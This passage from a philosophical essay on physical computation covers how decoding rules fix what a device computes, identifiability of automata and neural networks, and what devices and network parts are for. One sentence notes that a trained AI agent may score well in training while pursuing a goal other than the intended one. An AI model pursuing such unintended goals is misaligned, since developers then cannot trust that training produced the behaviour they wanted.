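functions. Swapping the output code adds nothing, since it just gives the 1s to the other two rows.

The four new readings of the XOR device are the self-dual functions. For example, one rule labels the pairs low-low and high-high as 0,0 and 0,1, and the pairs low-high and high-low as 1,0 and 1,1. Under this rule, the device seems to copy its first input. But the first digit is 1 exactly when the wires differ, so anyone who applies the rule has worked out the XOR before looking at the output.

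Finally, suppose the meaning of the output can depend on the input, so that a high output stands for 1 on one row and 0 on another. The interpreter can choose separately for each of the four rows, and the 2<sup>4</sup> choices give all 16 functions. The same is true of the XOR device and of a broken component whose output is always low.

| What the decoding rule may do | Rules | Readings of the AND device | Readings of the XOR device |
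|---|---|---|---|
| Use one code for all wires | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use a separate code on each wire | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Label the input pairs jointly | 48 | 8 | 6 |
| Vary the output code with the input (input labels fixed) | 16 | 16 | 16 |

How arbitrary a reading is depends on what the decoding rule may do. With one code for all wires, the engineer's measurements exclude 14 of the 16 functions. If the output code may vary with the input, they exclude none, and she could have produced her reading without measuring anything. Putnam's reading of a stone is also unconstrained by measurement, because his rule gives each minute whatever label the program requires. The degree of arbitrariness also depends on the device. Going from 8 rules to 48 adds four readings of the XOR device and none of the AND device.

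### Grouping the voltages

Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), describes an ambiguity that remains even if everyone agrees that high means 1 and low means 0. His example is a gate whose voltages can be low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) or high (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if medium counts as low, and OR if medium counts as high.

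Shagrir pairs this gate with another three-level gate, which computes XOR if medium counts as low and OR if medium counts as high. Under the first grouping, the pair adds two binary digits, with XOR giving the units and AND the carry. Under the second, both gates compute OR. He also describes a gate that computes AND under both groupings, but when both its inputs are medium, it turns two 0s into a 0 under the first grouping and two 1s into a 1 under the second.

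Unlike Putnam's readings, each of these uses the same grouping on every wire at all times and covers every combination of inputs. Shagrir points out that they satisfy the conditions that Chalmers and others put forward to exclude trivial readings. He claims only that an engineer could build large machines with such a double reading, not that every object has one.

### Whether content settles the matter

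Shagrir grants that a three-level gate implements both AND and OR. But he thinks it usually *computes* only one of them in a given setting, and that what its voltages represent determines which one. If low and medium both stand for zero and high stands for one, it computes AND. If someone moves the gate to a setting where medium and high both stand for one, it computes OR, though nothing inside it has changed.

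Shagrir gives a more concrete example in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Frances Egan. He imagines a gate with two voltage levels whose output is low only when both inputs are low. The gate is connected to a robot arm with a touch sensor on each side of its gripping surface. In one arrangement, high voltages stand for touch, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the other, low voltages stand for touch, and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched. The gate is the same in both arrangements, but OR explains how the first arm moves and AND explains how the second one does.

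In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan agrees that facts outside the gate make the difference, but says they are causal facts about how voltages affect the arm's behaviour, not facts about what represents what. This seems the best objection to Shagrir. Someone with the two wiring diagrams could predict every movement of both arms without mentioning representation. Shagrir could answer that the wiring gives the voltages their content, but then the content adds little to the wiring.

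Knowing what a two-level gate's voltages represent doesn't settle whether it computes OR or AND, unless they represent the numbers 0 and 1 themselves. Suppose high voltages represent touch and low voltages represent its absence. An engineer can still count either touch or its absence as 1. The first arm moves when there is touch on the left *or* on the right, which is the same as saying that it stays still when there is no touch on the left *and* none on the right. For the three-level gate, knowing what the voltages represent can settle whether medium belongs with low or with high.

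### Computing something more basic than AND or OR

*Mechanists* about computation explain a computer by its parts and how they interact. Dewhurst (2016), a mechanist, argues in *Individuation without representation* that the table of voltages is enough to identify which computation the device performs. In his view, calling that computation AND or OR adds a further description and may well depend on what the voltages represent. He also worries that Shagrir's view is circular if what a system represents depends in turn on what it computes.

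To show that the table is enough, Dewhurst compares the engineer's device with its mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. Either could serve as an AND gate in some circuit. But if both are in the same circuit and receive one high and one low input, the engineer's device outputs low and the mirror image outputs high, so we can tell them apart without labelling anything 0 or 1. The three-level gate is a device with three kinds of digit.

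Dewhurst's description is coarser than "AND" or "OR" because it doesn't distinguish between them, but finer because it includes the voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that two AND gates would then compute different functions if one ran on 0–10 volts and the other on 50–100, and an AND gate worked by water pressure would compute yet another. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests either letting the relevant experts decide which physical differences matter, as they do when comparing hearts, or accepting the conclusion. Accepting it would mean giving up multiple realisation.

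Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version of the view, as Shagrir describes it, avoids this problem by keeping the pattern in the table and dropping the volts. The labels A, B and C stand for whichever three physical conditions the gate distinguishes, so a hydraulic gate can match an electrical one. (A two-level device and its mirror image then match as well, which seems right if the only difference between them is which level we call high.)

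Shagrir still objects. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all do their job by computing the same two-level function, and somebody discovers that a few of them also respond differently to a third voltage level, which plays no part in the job. Most people would go on saying that the sensors perform the same computation, but on Coelho Mollo's view they don't, and he accepts this. An engineer needs the detailed pattern to predict everything a sensor might do, but it is less useful for saying what the sensors have in common, which is often why we describe them as computers.

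### Whether there is any fact to find

Fresco and colleagues hold that it is indeterminate whether the engineer's device computes AND or OR, because nothing about the device favours one labelling. The publisher's summary of Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, uses the word in the same strong sense, for cases where there is "no fact of the matter" about which function a system computes. Fresco and colleagues don't think this means that any object can be interpreted as running any program. The table of voltages is a scientific hypothesis, and an investigator can't choose it freely.

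Fresco and colleagues extend the point to quantities that vary smoothly. Suppose a box's output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 5, so the box adds. But if the numbers are logarithms to base ten, the inputs stand for 100 and 1,000, the output stands for 100,000, and the box multiplies. They argue that the same ambiguity affects a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Its cell body can be described as adding numbers, or as multiplying them by adding their logarithms. To justify preferring one description, a scientist has to look beyond the cell body, for instance at neighbouring structures. Fresco and colleagues also speculate that brains benefit from the ambiguity by using one group of neurons for several tasks.

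But if the neighbouring structures can determine the answer, it seems to be underdetermined only because the measurements were too narrow. And if there are no neighbouring structures, as with the engineer's device on her bench, it isn't clear what remains indeterminate. The device computes AND relative to the code in which high means 1, and OR relative to the one in which high means 0. Both statements are true, like the two about the train passenger, and each follows from the other.

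Fresco and colleagues reject the reply that the device computes "either AND or OR" because it is less informative than either answer alone and ends the investigation too early. The relational answer avoids the first objection because it names the code for each function, and so gives as much information as the voltage table. It also makes the two-level device's multiple readings harmless. But it gives a biologist no reason to prefer one code when explaining a locust's escape, so Fresco and colleagues' advice to look further still holds.

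### What complete input-output data settle

When the coding of a system's inputs and outputs is known and only its inside is hidden, there are exact results on how much an observer can learn about the inside from the system's behaviour.

In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied finite-state automata that produce an output in each state. Two states are *equivalent* if every sequence of inputs gives the same outputs from both, so an experimenter outside the machine cannot tell them apart. For example, suppose a box has a button, a lamp and four states, P, Q, R and S. Each press of the button moves the box to the next state, and from S it returns to P. The lamp is dark in P and R, and lit in Q and S. P and R are equivalent because the experimenter sees the same sequence whichever of the two the box starts in.

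We can find the equivalent states of any such machine by first grouping its states by output, which here gives {P, R} and {Q, S}. We then split any group whose members go to different groups on the same input, and repeat until no group splits. Neither group splits here, so two states, dark and lit, are enough to reproduce the behaviour. If the lamp glowed red in S and white in Q, then Q and S would start in different groups. P and R would separate in the next round, because P leads to Q and R leads to S, and all four states would be needed.

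Moore proved that the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states, provided that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Ashby's box with outputs f, g, h and j fails this condition because nothing leads back to g. The actual machine may have more states than the smallest one. For example, one state is enough to always print 0, but a box that always prints 0 may have Even and Odd states inside that never affect what it prints.

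Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine without prior knowledge of it, since a larger machine could give the same results throughout the experiment and then diverge. But if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and the machine meets the connection condition and has no equivalent states, a long enough experiment will identify it up to renaming of its states.

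Héctor Sussmann proved a similar result for neural networks in "Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map" (1992). He considered networks with one layer of $n$ hidden neurons between the input and a single output:

$$f(x) = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \tanh(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, and neuron $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$, an added constant $b_i$ and an outgoing weight $c_i$. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

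Listing the neurons in a different order leaves $f$ the same. So does reversing the sign of every number attached to a neuron, because the minus sign that comes out of tanh cancels the one on $c_i$. Sussmann showed that no other changes leave $f$ the same if the network is *irreducible*, which means that no $c_i$ is zero, no $w_i$ is all zeros, and no two neurons have the same incoming numbers or the same numbers with all signs reversed.

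This is because tanh curves whose incoming numbers differ in this way are linearly independent, so no weighted sum of them can equal a constant everywhere unless every weight is zero. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives zero for every input. That is possible only if each neuron in one network cancels against a neuron in the other, so the networks must be the same up to the order and signs of their neurons.

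An irreducible network with $n$ hidden neurons has $n! \times 2^n$ versions, because the neurons can be put in $n!$ orders and their signs chosen in $2^n$ ways. Three hidden neurons give 6 × 8 = 48 versions. Reversing a neuron's signs turns an activation of 0.8 into −0.8 without affecting the network's output, so we can't tell from its behaviour that a positive activation means "yes". This ambiguity is no more serious than the choice of which voltage to call 1, because anyone who knows which signs have changed can translate a reading of one version into a reading of another.

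The number of versions becomes infinite when the conditions fail. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If two neurons have identical incoming numbers, they can share their total outgoing weight in any proportion. Many modern networks use ReLU instead of tanh, which outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming numbers and halving its outgoing weights changes an activation of 3.2 to 6.4 but doesn't change the network's behaviour.

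## Purpose: what a device or component is for

An engineer could know every part of a device, and how it would respond to every input, without knowing what it is for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with the coin tester in a soft-drink machine, which he called a *two-bitser* because "two bits" is slang for a US quarter. When a quarter drops through the slot, the tester enters a state Dennett labelled Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless discs, called slugs, also put the tester into Q, and the same physics explains both cases. Accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who designed, own and use the tester want it to detect quarters.

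Dennett then imagined moving the tester to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The coins look different but have the same weight, size and composition, so a standard tester accepts both. In Panama the tester does its job when it accepts a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter is now a slug. The move changes neither the inside of the tester nor the counterfactuals about which coins would put it into Q. So Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals, which excludes many readings of a stone, can't determine what the tester is for.

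Dennett held that this depends on what someone selected the tester to do. If the Pepsi-Cola franchise holder in Panama chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection. If it arrived there by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although detecting quarter-balboas may become its job as soon as someone notices that it works. Dennett didn't think there was any deeper fact to find. Searle and others could agree about coin testers, but they disagreed when Dennett said the same of human thoughts, which in his view get their content from natural selection in much the same way.

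### Two ancient bronzes

Archaeologists often have to infer what an object was for because nobody is left to ask. Roman dodecahedra are hollow bronze objects, mostly between 4 and 11 cm across, with twelve five-sided faces. Each face has a round hole, usually of a different size from its neighbours, and each of the twenty corners has a knob. More than a hundred have turned up in Britain, France, Germany and nearby countries, mostly from the second to fourth centuries AD. No known Roman text or picture refers to them. People have proposed dozens of uses, including candlestick, rangefinder, pipe gauge, calendar for sowing grain, knitting tool and religious object.

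A dodecahedron's measurements rule out very few purposes. Examples vary in size, their faces carry no scale, and no moving parts connect one hole with another. Suppose someone suggests that a surveyor looked through two opposite holes and stepped back until a pole of known height just filled the view. The six pairs of opposite holes would then correspond to various distances, but another dodecahedron would give different distances, and an advocate of the idea can choose a pole to suit either. This is close to choosing a rule that turns a stone's temperatures into a list of primes.

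The Antikythera mechanism, which sponge divers recovered from a Greek shipwreck in 1901, was in much worse condition. It consists of 82 corroded fragments containing 30 gears, and early scholars took it for an astrolabe or an aid to navigation. The historian Derek de Solla Price used X-rays to count the gear teeth, and in *Gears from the Greeks* (1974) he worked out that one series of gears multiplies a rotation by

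$$\frac{64}{38} \times \frac{48}{24} \times \frac{127}{32} = \frac{254}{19}$$

The Moon travels round the zodiac almost exactly 254 times in 19 years, a cycle that ancient astronomers knew. So if the first gear turns once a year, the last one keeps pace with the Moon. Since 254 is twice the prime number 127, a maker who wanted this exact ratio needed a gear whose tooth count was a multiple of 127.

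In 2006, Tony Freeth and colleagues used CT scans to show that a large gear at the back of the Antikythera mechanism had 223 teeth. Eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, and 223 is a prime number. The gear helps drive a pointer around a four-turn spiral dial divided into 223 months. Signs engraved in some of the divisions mark possible solar or lunar eclipses and give the hour.

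A single match between a number of teeth and a number of months could be a coincidence. But the gears mesh, so changing one tooth count would change the ratio of a whole series of gears, and the ratios agree with periods that astronomers had recorded independently. The inscriptions also name the quantities on the dials, so scholars didn't have to supply the decoding rule. A dodecahedron has no comparable connections between its parts, no independent table of numbers to match and no labels. The gears and inscriptions settle what the mechanism calculated, but scholars still debate whether its owner used it for teaching, for astrology or to impress guests.

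### Two definitions of function

Philosophers use "function" in two main ways. One is a thing's *selected-effect function*, the effect that explains why a selection process kept or copied things of its kind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the standard examples of hearts, which are there to pump blood, and whiskers, which spread because cats with them reproduced more. A heart also makes a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have hearts.

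A thing's *causal-role function* is what it contributes to some larger capacity of the system that contains it. Robert Cummins defended this definition in "Functional Analysis" (1975). A thing's function in this sense depends on which capacity we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how blood circulates, but to make sounds if we want to explain how a doctor can diagnose a faulty valve.

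The 223-tooth gear has two causal roles. It helps to drive the eclipse dial, and it carries a pair of smaller gears that reproduce the Moon's changes in speed. The second role requires it to turn once in about 8.9 years. The maker seems to have planned for both roles. A 53-tooth gear helps to give the 223-tooth gear that speed, and a second 53-tooth gear cancels the first one's effect before the motion reaches the eclipse dial.

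Only the selected-effect definition directly explains why a broken part counts as faulty. A stopped heart is still for pumping, because pumping explains why its owner has a heart. Under the causal-role definition, a stopped heart has no pumping function because it contributes nothing to circulation, so we can call it faulty only by comparing it with other hearts or with its own past.

But the selected-effect definition makes function depend on history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a human being formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. His parts have all the causal roles of ours but no selected effects. Nicholas Shea, whose response Landau and Keren favour, accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as he learns from success and failure.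 If so, a system that has never evolved can still have functions.

### Flies, pellets and the disjunction problem

Frogs have cells in their eyes that respond to small dark moving spots, and a frog will snap at a lead pellet as well as at a fly. If the cells represent flies, the pellet causes an error, but there is no error if they represent small dark moving things, or even "fly or pellet". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because any apparent mistake disappears if we add its cause to the content with an "or". As Landau and Keren explain, correlation can't solve the problem, because the cells' activity correlates with all of these, and with the pattern of light on the retina.

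Selected effects don't settle whether the frog's signal represents flies or small dark moving things. Frogs survived by eating flies and not pellets, but where they evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things within reach were flies or other food, so the frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at small dark moving things. Philosophers who accept selected effects therefore still disagree about what the signal represents. Ruth Millikan looks to what the rest of the frog needs from the signal, which is food. Karen Neander looks to what the cells can detect, which is something small, dark and moving.

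Dennett thought that when several accounts of a function have good support, no further fact determines which is right. He also warned against always choosing the most cautious account. Many animals have nerve circuits that respond to left-right symmetrical patterns. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg pointed out that, in a world without buildings, the most common thing with a vertical axis of symmetry would be another animal facing the viewer. The more cautious description of the circuit, as only a symmetry detector, leaves out why it is useful to a fish, which turns to look and gets ready to flee when the circuit responds. If the circuit is described as a detector of watching animals, its response to a symmetrical rock counts as a false alarm.

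Both descriptions of the fish fit the circuit's responses, and Braitenberg's also explains what the fish does next, so they aren't arbitrary in the way a made-up reading of a stone is. But the facts about the fish don't determine which responses should count as mistakes.

### Training as a selecting process

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that training gives weights their functions, as natural selection gives organs theirs. On this view, the function of a particular set of weights is whatever it did to minimise the *loss*, the error that gradient descent reduces.

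One might object that training selects whole networks and not their parts. But gradient descent calculates a separate change for each weight. For a neuron with activation $a = \varphi(z)$, where $z$ is the total that goes into $\varphi$, the basic procedure replaces

$$w_i \quad\text{with}\quad w_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \, \varphi'(z) \, x_i$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ sets the step size, $\varphi'(z)$ is the slope of the neuron's activation function, and $\partial L / \partial a$ is the rate at which the loss changes as this neuron's activation rises. So each weight change depends on the neuron's effect on the loss, even though nobody gives the neuron a target. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on every training example, the slope is 0, so the formula never changes its incoming weights and training gives the neuron no purpose.

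The analogy with evolution isn't exact. Natural selection keeps some variants and loses others, while gradient descent repeatedly changes many weights at once in a single network. Some of a neuron's properties may be side effects or remnants of its random starting weights. But in one respect, the account suits networks better than it suits animals. Fred Dretske proposed that states acquire their content during a period of learning, and Fodor replied that this period has no clear end. For many networks it does have one, because developers fix the weights before anyone uses the network.

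The disjunction problem remains. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives the example of a lending model that learns to associate well-made clothes with high income, and so with creditworthiness. Suppose that every well-dressed applicant in the training data repaid and every badly dressed one defaulted, and that one neuron is active only for well-dressed applicants. Later, a well-dressed applicant defaults. The neuron's activation for him was an error if it represents creditworthiness, but not if it represents good clothes.

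Both descriptions match the neuron's activity on every training example. The formula contains only the numbers from those examples, so every step of training is the same under either description. Neander's approach favours the description that mentions clothes, because the neuron receives pixels from a photograph and nothing about the applicant's bank account. But it could equally favour a pattern of pixels that good clothes produce.

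Causal experiments can narrow the choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing both what makes a component activate and what happens afterwards. Researchers could show the lending model badly dressed millionaires and well-dressed debtors, then change the neuron's activation and see how the decision changes. If the neuron responds to the clothes in every case, "creditworthiness" is a poor description of what it detects, though it might still be a good description of how the rest of the model uses the neuron.

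*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost follows a simple circuit for comparing faces. If the network treats two different faces as the same and so gives the wrong label, it seems natural to say that it misrepresents them. That judgment assumes that the network ought to follow the simple circuit. A more complicated circuit could include the exception, and the network would follow that one without error.

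The training objective supplies a standard that an interpreter didn't invent afterwards, but it doesn't by itself tell us which circuit a network ought to follow. It gives every useful neuron the same purpose, lowering the loss, much as one could say that every organ is for reproduction. To say that one neuron lowers the loss by detecting edges and another by comparing faces, we need to find their causal roles.

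The training objective may also differ from what developers want. A language model trained only to predict text may answer a question with a popular misconception because people often do, which is good prediction but not what developers want from an assistant. Developers usually train such a model again to give helpful answers, so the same weights may have been useful for both objectives. They may then choose one of several trained versions to release, as the franchise holder chose the coin tester. A trained agent can also score well throughout training while pursuing something other than the intended goal. The objective is therefore useful evidence about what a network and its parts are for, but it doesn't fully determine their purpose.

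### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Removing a part might reveal its function if its history doesn't. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this and other methods from neuroscience on a chip whose design they already knew, a member of the MOS 6502 family used in early Apple and Atari machines. Others had photographed its circuits under a microscope and built a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

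To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The 6502's designers can't have put in any transistor for *Donkey Kong*, because the chip came out in 1975 and the game in 1981. As Jonas and Kording point out, the transistors belong to parts such as adders, which any program may use. Someone who didn't know the design might still conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. But knowing that a given transistor helped *Donkey Kong* to start doesn't tell us what it did, and a fourth game might need it too.

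This result is a reason to be cautious about *double dissociations*, a pattern that neuroscientists take seriously. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the pattern: damage to region A impairs ability X but not Y, while damage to region B impairs Y but not X. This is stronger evidence for separate functions than damage to A alone would be. But transistors that each stop a different game also fit the pattern, even though the chip has no separate region for either game.

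The other methods also found patterns. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method, which tests whether past activity in one area helps predict activity in another, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic. For *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

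Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real features of the design, but the researchers recognised them because they already knew what the signals were for.

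An electrical engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation on the contents of its registers and stores the result. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording's methods didn't recover this account, partly because all three games use the same basic operations, so sorting the transistors by game doesn't match how the chip is organized. Many steps also separate a transistor from the brightness of a pixel. And the method that produced the six components adds signals together, so it is poorly suited to finding parts nested inside other parts.

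### Whether the chip and the games were a fair test

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip, while brains evolved. Many programs can run on one chip, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware" and changes as the animal learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail.

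The point about software seems the best of these objections. Jonas and Kording compared whole programs, so it isn't surprising that they learned little about the hardware the programs share. They acknowledge that the games were a poor choice for isolating a single operation, and that the simulation was too slow for anyone to play them. If they had made the chip repeat one piece of arithmetic, removing transistors might have told them much more. They also say that someone who knew chips contain adders could have looked for one. So the study shows only that these methods didn't work when applied without a good hypothesis or a well-chosen task.

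Spare circuits make the results of damage harder to interpret, so Sejnowski's point about them doesn't justify the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts their song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Suddenly silencing the region also disturbs other regions that receive its signals. Similarly, when researchers disable a language model's attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore depends on how the rest of the network reacts as well as on what the head was doing.

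*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that trained networks would be a better test of neuroscience's tools than a microprocessor, because they resemble brains more closely and researchers can observe and alter every part. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses. Lindsay thinks this is an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. Lindsay says they should instead use the method to form a hypothesis and then test its predictions with new experiments.

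Neuroscientists often take a cell's strong response to a particular stimulus as a sign that the cell matters for processing that stimulus. The kind of test described above has already counted against that assumption. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which such selectivity mattered much less than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance. Even a hypothesis that passes every new experiment can leave open which of a part's effects the part is there to produce. That question was easier to answer for the chip, because its designers had decided what each part was for.

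### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll argues that engineered software can always be judged against a purpose, because somebody chose to build or use it and must have had some reason to think it suitable. In his view, people who call a computer system inscrutable make a category error by looking for the answer in its machinery. He thinks they should ask what the system was meant to do, who decided this and which alternatives were rejected, and then measure its inputs, outputs and consequences. When outsiders can't get this information, he blames the power of the people who control the system more than the technology.

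This works well for the lending model. The lender wants to know who will repay, so the model was wrong about the well-dressed defaulter, whatever its neuron represented. Kroll says that a lender checking whether a model suits its purpose should reject one that relies on clothes. Neither judgment requires solving the disjunction problem first.

A stated purpose can still leave hard choices. Kroll discusses COMPAS, a program that helps American courts assess how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll notes that this followed mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same level of risk for everyone. The program could meet that requirement and still be unfair by another standard, so someone had to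 decide which standard should take priority.

Kroll also concedes that people too often apply machine learning to data without considering what the result should capture or what it is for. He calls using inadequate technology in this way malpractice. The criticism may be fair, but it changes the claim that software always has a purpose into a claim that its makers should always give it one. "A helpful assistant" is too vague a purpose to judge every use of a language model by, but a hospital that adopts a model to summarise patients' notes can set a more definite requirement, such as that no summary omits an allergy. It can then test for that, just as the franchise holder in Panama can test a coin tester with quarter-balboas.

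Kroll's argument applies to whole systems but is much less helpful for their parts. The designers of the 6502 chose its adders, but nobody at the hospital or the developer chose what a particular neuron should respond to. Two networks with quite different neurons could both meet all the hospital's requirements, so the system's purpose doesn't determine what each neuron is for.

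## How much work the decoding rule may do

An obvious objection to contrived interpretations is that the decoding rule does the computing, and the physical system only supplies states to label with the answers. For example, anyone who reads a stone's temperatures as the first five primes has to know the primes already. But every decoding rule does some work, since even a person reading a calculator has to recognise the shapes on its display. So anyone who raises this objection needs a way to decide how much work is too much.

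### A waterfall that plays chess

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the objection more precise in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using a waterfall as his example. The laws of physics take each initial state of the water to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, no two initial states lead to the same final one. An interpreter can pick $n$ initial states, $s_1$ to $s_n$, which lead to final states $t_1$ to $t_n$. For any reordering $\sigma$ of the numbers 1 to $n$, the interpreter can label $s_i$ with $i$ and $t_i$ with $\sigma(i)$, and then say that the waterfall computes $\sigma$.

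With four states, for example, the waterfall can double or triple a number and give the remainder after division by 5:

| Initial state | Label | Final state | Label if it doubles | Label if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | $t_1$ | 2 | 3 |
| $s_2$ | 2 | $t_2$ | 4 | 1 |
| $s_3$ | 3 | $t_3$ | 1 | 4 |
| $s_4$ | 4 | $t_4$ | 3 | 2 |

Putnam's reading of a stone covered only one run, but this one covers every initial state on the list. If the waterfall had started in $s_3$, it would therefore have given the right answer for 3. With enough states, the initial labels could be chess positions and the final labels the same positions with a good move added.

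Aaronson asked how a player would use the waterfall to choose chess moves. She would need fast ways to turn a position into an initial state and to read a move off the final state. But to know which move belongs to $t_3$, she has to find a good move in the position assigned to $s_3$, and the waterfall doesn't help her find it. Aaronson conjectured that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't use it and needs similar time and memory. He thought this overwhelmingly likely, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would need detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls.

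He requires "reasonable" descriptions of the water's states, which excludes those with the chess moves already written in. This may seem to assume his conclusion, but he replied that every computational problem comes with a choice of encoding. Factoring a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors, but nobody thinks this makes factoring easy.

It is less clear what follows if the conjecture is true. Suppose we replace the waterfall with a chess computer. A program that consults it only has to pass on the position and copy the reply, while a program that ignores it must do all the searching, so the chess computer clearly contributes something. Now suppose a program has to add two numbers and may consult a pocket calculator. Entering the digits takes about as many steps as adding them, so the program gains nothing from the calculator. The calculator does add the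 numbers, though, so a system can fail Aaronson's test and still compute the function.

Aaronson called the test "perfectly observer-independent", and in one respect he was right, because it depends on whether a fast decoding rule exists, not on whether anyone has it or wants it. Cryptographers know how to make a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. If a computer searched for chess moves in this way, its output would be gibberish to anyone without the key. But a fast decoding program containing the key would still exist, even if everybody lost the key.

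The test is factual, but it concerns what the waterfall can contribute to chess. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on what actually happens inside a system could accept the whole argument and still ask why it should matter how much computation the decoding rule needs. They could also object, as Maudlin does, that the test depends on what the waterfall would have done from other initial states.

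### Fixing the rule before the run

Copeland's requirement that interpreters devise their labels beforehand excludes the stone that lists primes, but not a clock that does the same. An interpreter can write down in advance the rule that the $n$th hour from now stands for the $n$th prime. The rule will stay correct for as long as the clock runs, but the interpreter will have to find every prime.

Requiring the decoding rule to be fixed before the system is used also excludes some good interpretations. Scholars worked out how to read the Antikythera mechanism some two thousand years after anyone last turned it, and the delay doesn't make their reading any worse. Fixing a rule early prevents an interpreter from fitting it to the results, much as registering a prediction prevents a scientist from changing it to match the data. This gives us more reason to trust the interpretation, but it isn't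 part of what makes the interpretation true.

### Limiting its length

Putnam's rule has an entry for every minute, so it gets longer as the run does, while the rule for reading a computer's memory stays the same length however long the computer runs. This difference gives some reason to accept only short rules.

The standard measure of length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. There is no general method for calculating it, though any program that produces the object gives an upper limit. It depends on the programming language. If a language had a single symbol for "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", Putnam's definition of A would be only one symbol long.

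The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Let $K_L(x)$ be the complexity of $x$ in language $L$. For any two general-purpose languages $L$ and $M$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_L(x) - K_M(x)| \le c$$

This is because putting an interpreter for $M$, written in $L$, in front of the shortest program for $x$ in $M$ gives a program for $x$ in $L$. The new program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every $x$. The same argument works with $L$ and $M$ swapped.

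If one rule is longer than another by $g$ bits in $M$, it is longer by at least $g - 2c$ bits in $L$. So if each interpreter is 10,000 bits long, the same rule is simpler in both languages whenever the gap exceeds 20,000 bits. That is enough to reject a rule with millions of unrelated entries. But Putnam's seven-minute rule needs only a few entries, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same rule is simpler in both languages when the difference is that small. The theorem also puts no limit on $c$. For any rule, however contrived, somebody can design a general-purpose language that expresses it in one symbol.

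A bigger problem is that some short rules do all the computing themselves. Consider the rule "to label the stone in minute $n$, run WordStar for $n$ steps and use the state it is in". This is only one line longer than WordStar, and it covers a run of any length. Requiring a rule to be shorter than the program it finds in the system would exclude this rule, but it would also exclude some good readings. A program that prints the digits of π takes only a few lines, while full instructions for reading a laptop's memory from its voltages might fill a book, so the requirement would reject a good reading of a laptop that is printing π.

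### Limiting its computing cost

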